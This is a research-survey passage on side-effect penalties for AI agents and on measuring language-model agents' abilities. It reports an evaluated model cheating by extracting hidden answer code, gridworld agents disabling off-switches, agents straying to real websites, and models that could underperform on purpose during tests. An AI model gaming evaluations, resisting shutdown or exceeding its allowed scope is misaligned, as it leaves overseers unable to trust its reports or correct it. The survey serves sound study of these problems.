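A bounded agent has to decide which improvements to make, and this decision uses the same limited resources. Suppose an agent with one chip has 100 seconds to solve the safe's puzzle and checks one candidate per second. It could spend 40 seconds rewriting its checking program, with an even chance of tripling its speed and an even chance of no change. It would check 100 candidates without the rewrite and either 180 or 60 with it, an average of 120.

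It could also find out first whether the rewrite will work. If this takes x seconds, the agent checks an average of

$$\tfrac12\cdot 3(60-x)+\tfrac12(100-x)=140-2x$$

candidates. A test of 5 seconds gives 130, better than either alternative. A test of more than 10 seconds is worse than rewriting without one, and a test of more than 20 seconds is worse than never having considered the rewrite. So the agent needs an estimate of x before it can decide whether to test. Estimating x takes time too, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate it.

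Russell and Subramanian describe this regress as the weakness of metalevel rationality, the idea that an agent should choose its calculations as carefully as its actions. Making that choice also takes time, and it is often a harder problem than the original one. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs over all the situations they might face. The best program may follow a crude rule such as "always try the rewrite," which is optimal if it works better on average than any rule that requires more calculation. Orseau and Ring similarly calculate each program's value from outside and select the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself.

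Both solutions end the regress for a theorist who can compare all programs without using any computing time. The agent in front of the safe cannot do this, so its power depends on the rule it uses to decide when to improve itself. With 100 seconds, an agent that never rewrites opens the safe with probability 10%, one that always rewrites with probability 12%, and one that runs the 5-second test first and rewrites if the result is positive with probability 13%. With 50 seconds, the same three rules give 5%, 2% and 3%. To know how much an agent could gain by improving itself, an evaluator therefore has to know what improvements are possible, how the agent chooses them, and how much time it will have.

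## Side-effect penalties computed from learned values

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) makes an agent's power part of its goal by subtracting a penalty from its usual reward when it changes how well it could do on a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues proposed the method in *Conservative Agency* for designers who can describe a task but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. For example, a factory robot rewarded only for making widgets might break a machine to save a few seconds. If the penalty leads it to leave the machine intact, the designers can still correct the reward later.

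The definition uses the agent's optimal value for each of the other goals. In practice, the agent has to learn these values, so the penalty depends on what the agent estimates it can achieve.

### The penalty and how an agent learns it

The penalty uses Q-values. Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent would collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that goal. The agent must also be able to do nothing, an action written as ∅. The agent then maximizes

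$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here R is the task reward, and i indexes the auxiliary goals, which the designers can generate at random. Dividing by the denominator expresses the change as a share of what the agent could achieve by waiting, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot in the hall of the five-room house can also wait, γ is 0.9, and the auxiliary goals are to be in the closet, the kitchen and the study. If it waits, the Q-values for these goals are 8.1, 7.29 and 7.29, which add up to 22.68. Going left raises the closet value to 9 and lowers the other two to 0, a total change of 15.48, or 68% of that sum. Going right lowers the closet value to 0 and raises the other two to 8.1, a total change of 9.72, or 43%. If both directions suit its task equally well, the robot goes right because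 the penalty is smaller.

The formula also penalizes increases in ability because an agent that hides from people about to switch it off keeps abilities it would lose by doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. After each step from s to s′, it does the following:

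1. For each auxiliary goal, it adds the reward it just received for that goal to γ times its best current estimate from s′.
2. It moves its old estimate for s and a toward this total.
3. It calculates the penalty and R_AUP from its current estimates.
4. It updates its estimate for the penalized task in the same way, with R_AUP as the reward. It uses these last estimates to choose actions.

Turner and colleagues prove that all the estimates converge with probability 1 under standard conditions, which include trying every action in every state repeatedly. The auxiliary estimates converge first, which makes the penalty converge, and then the task values. The proof does not bound the penalty's error before it converges. It also requires the agent to keep taking destructive actions during training, which is harmless only if someone can reset the environment.

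### Counting reachable states

Relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaces the auxiliary goals with the states of the environment. If s is the present state and s′ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the penalty is the average loss of reachability:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\text{Reach}(s';x)-\text{Reach}(s;x),\,0\big)$$

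Without discounting, a robot that waits in the hall can reach all five rooms. If it goes left, it can reach one, so the penalty is 4/5, and if it goes right, it can reach three, so the penalty is 2/5. AUP becomes a version of this measure if each auxiliary goal rewards a single state and the formula counts only decreases.

Averaging over states makes the penalty depend on the amount of damage. A simpler rule, which penalizes an agent when it cannot return to its starting point, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, that rule also gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage.

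### When the estimates are wrong

Suppose a bridge leads to a place where the agent could earn 10 on an auxiliary goal. Burning the bridge lowers the auxiliary value to 0, while a harmless act, such as moving a chair, leaves it at 10. With exact values and no scaling, the penalty is 10 for burning the bridge and 0 for moving the chair.

Now suppose the agent has rarely crossed the bridge and values the far side at only 1. It also estimates each Q-value with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of √2, and because the penalty takes absolute values, errors in either direction increase it. The table gives the average penalties.

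| | Exact values | Right on average, with errors | Far side valued at 1, no errors | Far side valued at 1, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the bridge | 10 | 10.0 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Harmless act | 0 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 |

In the last column, the harmless act still gets the smaller penalty on average, but it gets the larger one about 42% of the time, so the agent cannot rely on a single comparison.

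A larger λ doesn't solve this. Suppose burning the bridge gains the agent 1 unit of task reward. When the values are exact, a λ just above 0.1 is enough to deter it. In the last column, λ must be above 0.71, and the penalty for the harmless act then lowers the agent's reward by 0.81 on average. Doing nothing is never penalized, because its penalty is the difference between an estimate and itself. The agent therefore gives up harmless acts that would gain it less than about 0.8.

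Counting only decreases would reduce the effect of the errors. The average penalties in the last column would be 1.20 for burning the bridge and 0.56 for the harmless act. But the agent would again have no reason to accept shutdown.

The original formula divides the penalty by the total Q-value, which corrects for an agent that underestimates every goal by the same factor. If reaching the far side is the agent's only auxiliary goal, burning the bridge destroys 100% of the total whether the agent values that goal at 10 or at 1. The correction fails when the agent underestimates only some goals. Suppose the far side is worth 10 but the agent values it at 1, and a second goal, on the near side, is worth 10 and the agent knows this. Burning the bridge then destroys half of the total, but the agent calculates a loss of 1/11, or 9%.

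Before the agent has learned anything, its estimates are all equal, so every act has a penalty of 0. Starting with high estimates would not help, because the penalty depends only on differences between estimates. The reachability measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* has almost the same problem at first. It initially assumes that no state can reach any other, so every act that changes the state gets the same penalty of 1/|𝒮|, whether or not it breaks something.

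Later learning does not correct these early penalties, because the agent compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. If it burns the bridge while it values the far side at 1, its penalty is about 1. When it later discovers what the far side was worth, it compares two futures that both lack a bridge, so it receives no further penalty. Similarly, an agent that picks up a key before it understands locks receives almost no penalty for the power it will gain from the key.

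### Tests in small gridworlds

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. In "Options," the agent can reach its goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. In "Damage," it can bump into a person. In "Correction," the agent is shut down before it reaches the goal unless it disables an off-switch, and the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone. In "Offset," it earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and might then put it back on the belt. In "Interference," it might block a pallet on its way to a person.

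The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals and trained for 6,000 episodes, taking random actions in the first 4,000. The score added 1 for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect, which the agent could not observe. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
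| AUP, Q-learning only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, with a perfect model for looking ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP with a model, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The agent in the third row used learned auxiliary values, but it also had a perfect model of the environment and looked nine steps ahead. Without the model, AUP failed the shutdown test because the Q-value of waiting assumes that the agent will act optimally for the auxiliary goal from the next step on, which means disabling the switch then. If the auxiliary goal gives 1 per step for staying on, disabling the switch now instead of one step later changes the value by only 1. Compared with an actual shutdown, the change would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. The model solves this by predicting what happens if the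 agent keeps waiting.

This version of relative reachability failed "Offset" because it compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent was penalized for the intact vase until it put the vase back on the belt. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* shows that comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step removes this problem. With that comparison, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well on conveyor-belt and box puzzles.

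*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses the box puzzle. Pushing the box straight down scores 45 and the safe detour scores 43, but a hidden penalty lowers the first score to 35. A side-effect penalty therefore needs to exceed only two points to make the detour score higher.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough for the penalty to work in "Options." Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others. They also found that performance peaked at a discount factor γ of about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values then took more experience to learn. The limits of learning therefore affected the penalty even in worlds with a few dozen states.

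These worlds are easy cases in other ways too. Their dynamics are deterministic, and the agent can repeat the same mistake over thousands of episodes. In the reachability experiments, the penalty's weight was also chosen by its effect on the hidden safety score. Designers who could measure that score in a real application could put it in the reward and would not need a penalty on lost options.

### SafeLife

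The next test used SafeLife, a much larger environment. It is a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent gets points for building patterns or removing red cells, and it can destroy fragile green patterns in the process. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

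Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried this with a single auxiliary goal. The game has billions of states, and a reward drawn at random for each possible screen would be extremely hard to learn, so they built one that had some structure:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded the screens.
2. A neural network learned to compress each screen into one number. This number became the auxiliary reward.
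3. A second network spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward.
4. They froze the second network and trained the agent on its task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The experiments used an unscaled penalty and measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent trained without a penalty using PPO, a common training algorithm.

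| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting screen led to fewer side effects than AUP, but also less reward, when the task was to remove red cells and when there were more green cells. The agent causes almost all changes in those tasks. When new cells appeared at random, the simpler penalty failed, and its agent usually earned no reward.

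The study could not compare the learned Q-values with exact ones. Turner and colleagues prove that an act changes an exact value by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) if the agent can get from either resulting state to the other within k steps. With their γ of 0.97 and rewards between 0 and 1, the change is at most 1 if one step is enough, on a scale that goes up to about 33. A neural network's estimates can exceed this limit.

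Some results suggest that the quality of the estimates mattered. When the network compressed each screen into more numbers, the auxiliary goals became harder to learn and side effects tended to increase. With one number per screen and many different levels, reward fell. The authors suspect that the encoder could not represent so many levels, which made the auxiliary reward noisier. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, which surprised them because more goals had helped in the small grid worlds. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. Noisy estimates could cause this, as in the bridge example, but so can a large λ with exact values.

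The size of AUP's improvement over PPO is clearer than its cause. AUP had fewer side effects than PPO on all four tasks, and even its worst setting did so in a separate sweep over different numbers of levels. But the agents sometimes learned their tasks faster with the penalty than without it, so the paper suggests that the penalty may also have acted as a useful hint during training. A version that used a random projection of the screen instead of the learned compression cut side effects by 48% when cells appeared at random, but did not reduce them when the task was to remove red cells.

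### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, base a similar method on the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterward. Their agent is also rewarded for how quickly it could reach a randomly chosen state if its current task were over. This reward is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps it would need. If it has broken a vase, it earns nothing for any future task that requires the vase.

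This reward gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, since future tasks might involve the food. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary second agent, which starts in the state the world would be in if the first had done nothing since the beginning. The first agent earns the reward only once both have reached the target, so the reward becomes γ^max(n, n′), where n′ is the second agent's number of steps. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the second agent never reaches the target, so the first gains nothing by taking the food. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to interfere.

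The paper tests the method in grid worlds, using a network trained to estimate the values for all target states. The version with the second agent avoided both side effects and interference. Without the second agent, the method interfered, and a reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step.

If both agents act on learned policies, the comparison with a second agent excludes tasks that are possible but that the learner cannot do, as well as tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the target is two steps away across the bridge. Burning the bridge then lowers the reward for this future task from 0.81 to 0. But if the learner hasn't discovered how to cross, the imagined second agent never arrives either, so burning the bridge incurs no penalty.

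Krakovna and colleagues also disagree with Turner about what to compare the agent's actions with. Suppose a robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the robot compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, it is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing would leave the vase broken, so the robot has no reason to close the door. They therefore compare with inaction from the beginning, the baseline that made agents put the rescued vase back on the belt. Asked about the door on AXRP, Turner said he did not know how to get the benefits of both baselines.

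### Recent penalties without attainable values

More recent work often keeps a penalty but calculates it differently. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses several Q-functions and compares each act with inaction, but penalizes only negative effects. In the "Correction" grid world, the agent whose penalty counted only decreases disabled its off-switch.

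*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. The system raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it otherwise, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target.

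They tested this on 300 software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the problems but accepted a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a vulnerability in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. The cautious default, the least thorough patch, solved 12.0% on its own, so most of the safety came from choosing it.

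The method still depends on how well the overseers can tell acts apart. If an unsafe act can gain at most B and its penalty is at least κ, a λ of B/κ is enough to prevent it. Overseers who see little difference between a harmful act and the default give the act a small penalty, so λ must be large, as it must for the agent that undervalues the far side of the bridge. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

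*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalizes language-model agents when the favors they do for one another damage the work of an absent team. The penalty lowered the rate of harm among favors designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favors that agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Neither this test nor the one on software problems uses attainable values, so neither shows whether a language model could estimate its own well enough for AUP.

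### Whose options the penalty protects

All of the penalties based on attainable values protect the agent's options, but people may be able to use things that the agent can't. For example, if a bridge carries people safely but is too weak for the robot, the robot loses no attainable value by burning it, even if its value estimates are exact.

| Basis of the penalty for burning a bridge | Robot uses it well | Robot could use it but hasn't learned to | Only people can use it |
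|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's exact values | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot's learned values | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| People's exact values, if the far side is worth 10 to them | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that when someone breaks a vase, the harm seems to be that the owner can no longer use it, not that the robot can't. Turner replied that it is much easier to specify what a robot can do than what a person can do. He also argued that the robot's abilities matter because, if people can still correct the robot and it can still do what they really want, their loss is limited. This assumes that the robot's value for a goal reflects the person's. Turner acknowledged that this is not always true, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

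Turner's dissertation makes the role of correction explicit by modeling the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after some time. The AI therefore tries to stay able to do well on many plausible objectives. For this purpose, the robot's own abilities are the right thing to protect, because no later instruction will require it to cross the bridge if it can never do so.

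The argument does not cover people who wanted to cross the bridge themselves. It also does not support using the robot's present abilities instead of those it could acquire. If the person gives the instruction after further training, what matters is whether the robot can cross by then. In the second column, the learned penalty of 1 is too low even if we care only about the robot.

*Conservative Agency* offers a partial answer to the second problem. It speculates that designers could first train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use the Q-values from these tasks as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent could then estimate what it would lose by damaging any of these things. This protects whatever the designers thought to teach, but the method was originally appealing because they would not have to list what matters.

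Another option is to weight the outcomes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes that people value the reachability of some states far more than others, and suggests learning the weights from human feedback. But weights don't help with the weak bridge, because the robot's reachability of the far side is 0 both before and after the fire, and remains 0 when multiplied by any weight.

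Calculating the penalty from people's abilities would cover the weak bridge, but it requires a model of what people can do, as Heitzig and Potham's measure does. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes protecting the narrower ability of a supervisor to intervene in a group of interacting agents. It is a research agenda and reports no test of such a penalty. It also sets a minimum level of service alongside a limit on risk, because shutting everything down would satisfy any risk limit but provide no service.

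## Measuring the abilities of language-model agents

Measures that use an agent's own policy require an evaluator to know what the agent would do for each goal. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly describes the current situation to a language model, such as GPT-4o, and carries out the action that the model writes back. Its policy is the probability of every possible reply in every possible situation. There are too many of these probabilities to list, but an evaluator with access to the model can investigate the policy by running the agent and sampling its replies.

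Language-model agents also avoid one difficulty with suboptimal POWER, which is that some agents, such as a trained Atari player, may have no place to insert a different goal. An evaluator can write any goal into a language model's prompt, the text it receives as input, though the agent may not pursue it.

### Estimating influence from recorded behavior

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate effective empowerment, the information that actions carry into the future under the policy the agent actually follows. Their method has four steps:

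1. Run the agent many times with varied goals and record every observation and action as text. For each step, also pick a later observation from the same run, with nearer ones more likely.
2. Convert each text into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Train two scoring functions to pick out the real later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. One function receives the present observation and the action, and the other receives only the present observation.
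4. Subtract the second score from the first and average the difference over the recorded steps.

If o is the present observation, a the action and o\* the later observation, the difference between the scores approximates

$$\log\frac{P(o^*\mid o,a)}{P(o^*\mid o)}$$

Suppose the robot on the landing takes each door half the time. The probability that it ends up in the kitchen is 1 if we know it went left, and 1/2 if we don't. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives 1 bit. The calculation doesn't use goals or rewards, and the prompts include goals only so that the agent does a variety of things.

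Song and colleagues tested the method in two text games where they could calculate the true values. In one, the agent walks around a 5 × 5 grid containing boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between three rods. The estimates ranked states much as the true values did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order.

A simpler method is to count how often each observation follows each action, but this treats two descriptions of the same position as different states. When Song and colleagues rephrased the grid descriptions, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for their method. The results for the rephrased Tower of Hanoi are less clear. Their method also did better in the main comparison, but in an appendix its average estimate is 0.025 bits, while the true value is 0.295.

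Unlike the variational estimates of empowerment, these estimates can be too high. In the grid, the average estimate was 0.149 bits, compared with a true value of 0.134. The estimates can also be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

### Influence and task performance

Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a stand-in for an agent's general ability. They use a theorem by Myers and colleagues, which says that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward over many goals if the agent is Boltzmann-rational. The proof relies on Boltzmann rationality to show that, in the long run, the agent's actions carry no more information about the future than about its goal. This does not hold for an agent that presses one of two unlabelled buttons at random, because its choice can affect the future but carries no information about its goal.

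The estimate doesn't need this assumption, and Song and colleagues treat the link between empowerment and ability as a hypothesis to test. The guarantee in their version of the theorem also covers reward plus a bonus for unpredictable choices, rather than reward alone. The case for using empowerment in this way therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

In the two games, empowerment rose and fell with average reward when they changed the model, its memory or its instructions. They then tried WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but on the shopping site there was no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of four models and four sites, the correlation was 0.39. None of five simpler measures, such as the number of different pages the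 agent visited, had a correlation with reward above 0.16.

These comparisons discount reward, so slow successes count for less. The results for three of the models on the site that imitates Reddit show how much the discounting matters.

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
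| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high empowerment but did poorly on the tasks. In about 40% of its runs it left the test site for outside websites, often the real Reddit, so its actions had many different results.

A similar problem appeared in a customer-service test in which agents call software tools. On airline tasks, larger models had more empowerment and earned more reward. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest models had the most empowerment because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages. In both cases, the agents' actions varied for reasons unrelated to their goals, contrary to the Boltzmann assumption.

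Empowerment may be more useful for noticing when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one site, so the agent had to find a username and password. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The site gave no reward for logging in, so a monitor could look for such jumps in empowerment without listing every kind of access in advance. But the score reflects only what the agent does, so an agent that could log in but never tries would not stand out.

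### Success rates and reliability

The more common way to measure an agent's abilities is to give it tasks and count its successes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarizes the results as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes human experts. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts the probability of success from task length, then finds the length at which that probability is 50% or 80%.

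The lengths at 50% and 80% can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, reported METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%.

The required reliability can also change which agent ranks higher. According to tdo, Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3 (1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes) but a shorter 80% horizon. The 80% horizon of o3 was 20 minutes, tied for the longest of any model before GPT-5.

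METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on any faulty ones. We can roughly estimate it by assuming that the odds of success fall as a power of task length. The resulting curve through GPT-5's two published horizons reaches 99% at about half a minute.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success can vary from task to task. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success. Three attempts would then produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, compared with about 62% under GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the mixed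 tasks.

The estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, no need to deal with other agents, and few penalties for mistakes. An agent that does well on such tasks may do much worse on ordinary work.

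Figures from OpenAI support the concern about real work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that horizons at 80% success are much shorter on real research than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

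### Which ways of succeeding count

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

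| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. The model's ranking also depends on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

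Part of the disagreement is about the goal. An agent that finds the hidden answer has attained the goal of making the tests pass, but not the goal of writing a working program. POWER and reachability count every route that the environment allows, including one that exploits a bug, so by these measures the agent would be able to make the tests pass. This ability matters to someone who wants to know whether an agent can get around restrictions, but not to someone who wants to use it as a programmer.

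Even so, 270 hours is a poor measure of the ability to cheat. The length of a task is the time people need to solve it properly, and finding a leaked answer might take them ten minutes. Counting cheating as failure could instead underestimate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly.

METR's later tests depend less on automatic scoring. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems,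 and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Using human judges makes it harder for a model to pass by exploiting a bug in the scoring program, but the result then depends on the judges' standards.

### Why a failure proves little

Success without cheating shows that an agent can do a task under the test conditions. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model might succeed with a different setup. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's best performance. METR, for example, tries out the software around the model on a small set of tasks before it runs the main test.

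Small changes in setup can have large effects on an agent's measured abilities. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the agent in the grid to reason before it acted, its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. In their login test, GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, and in none of 20 runs when it couldn't. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, when the setup removed its reasoning after every move. It scored 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

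Further training can extend an agent's abilities in ways that no prompt will reveal, as practice did in the room with 1,000 buttons.

An agent may also fail to do something because it isn't trying to. A chess master who always plays to win, for example, could lose on purpose but doesn't. The METR post on GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the model reasoned about the test environment, but not that it held back. A model that recognizes a test could in principle do worse on purpose, and its scores would then reflect its choices as well as its abilities.

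Chance adds to the uncertainty because METR runs each task only six times. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time will fail all six attempts about half the time, and one that succeeds one time in 1,000 will almost certainly fail all six. If people use the second agent for a million similar tasks, it will succeed about 1,000 times.

For these reasons, evaluators often treat test results as a lower bound on what an agent can do. This is reasonable for the tasks in the test, provided that the successes are genuine and there are enough runs, but it does not make a time horizon a lower bound on general ability. METR says its estimates of human working time are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day. This makes horizons look longer than they would if the human times came from experienced staff.

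### The agent as it is and as it could be made

An evaluator can measure an agent with its present setup or ask how well it could do after improvements. Let p(e) be its success rate with setup e, which includes the prompt, tools, memory and any extra training, and let E_c be the set of setups that cost at most c to build. Its ability at budget c is then

$$A_c=\max_{e\in E_c}p(e)$$

When c is 0, the score measures the agent as it is. As c grows, the score never falls, but it reflects the original agent less and less. With enough money, someone could retrain the model completely, and the score would approach that of the best program the hardware can run, which Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimal.

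The budget can change how agents compare. GPT-4o-mini never logged in, even with memory of its previous step. Without memory, GPT-4o never logged in either, but with one step of memory it succeeded 75% of the time.

The appropriate budget depends on who can change the setup. If a company runs a model in a fixed program that nobody else can alter, the most relevant figure is the model's success rate in that program. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can retrain it, so the evaluator has to estimate what a determined user could achieve. Testing shows only how far the evaluator got with the time and money available.

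The agent may also be able to change its own setup. An agent that can save files can leave notes for its next step, much as the robot in the corridor used a stone as memory. Blocking the agent's access to its previous steps therefore limits what it can do only if it can't store the same information somewhere else.

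## What philosophers mean by being able to do something

An evaluator who says that a language model can do a task may mean that some setup would lead the model to succeed, or that the model usually succeeds when given the task. Philosophers have long disagreed about similar readings of "can" for people. The main readings correspond to choices in the formal measures of power, so many of the philosophical objections apply to the measures too.

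People have abilities they aren't using. Someone sitting down can still walk. An ability must therefore concern what the agent does in situations that may never occur, and philosophers disagree about which situations count. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, traces the two most popular answers to different fields. The view that ability concerns what would happen if the agent tried comes from the debate about free will, and the view that ability is a kind of possibility comes from logic and linguistics. Jaster finds little exchange between supporters of the two views.

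### What would happen if the agent tried

According to the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. David Hume suggested something similar in 1748, when he described liberty as a power to act or not act as the will decides. G. E. Moore developed the idea in 1912. The analysis appeals to philosophers who think people could have acted differently even if the laws of nature settle everything that happens, because it can still be true that a person would have done something else if they had tried.

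The analysis resembles the function pol in suboptimal POWER. Trying to open a safe is like giving pol the goal of an open safe, and under the analysis, whether the agent can open the safe depends on whether the resulting behavior opens it. With one attempt at 1,000 codes, it almost never does.

In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer published a well-known counterexample to the view that a person can do something whenever they would do it if they chose to. Someone offers a man a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological aversion to it and cannot bring himself to touch it. He would take a piece if he chose to, so the view implies that he can. Yet he seems unable to, because he cannot make that choice.

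One reply is that the analysis covers only physical ability, not psychological obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) answers that our ordinary notion of ability includes both the physical and the psychological. Donald Davidson's proposal to replace "tried" with "had desires and beliefs in favor of it" doesn't help either, because the aversion also prevents the desire. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, instead question whether a person with such a phobia would succeed even if they tried.

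The expert with only one goal raises the same difficulty for suboptimal POWER. The expert would press a different button if it had a different goal, but it may have no way to acquire one.

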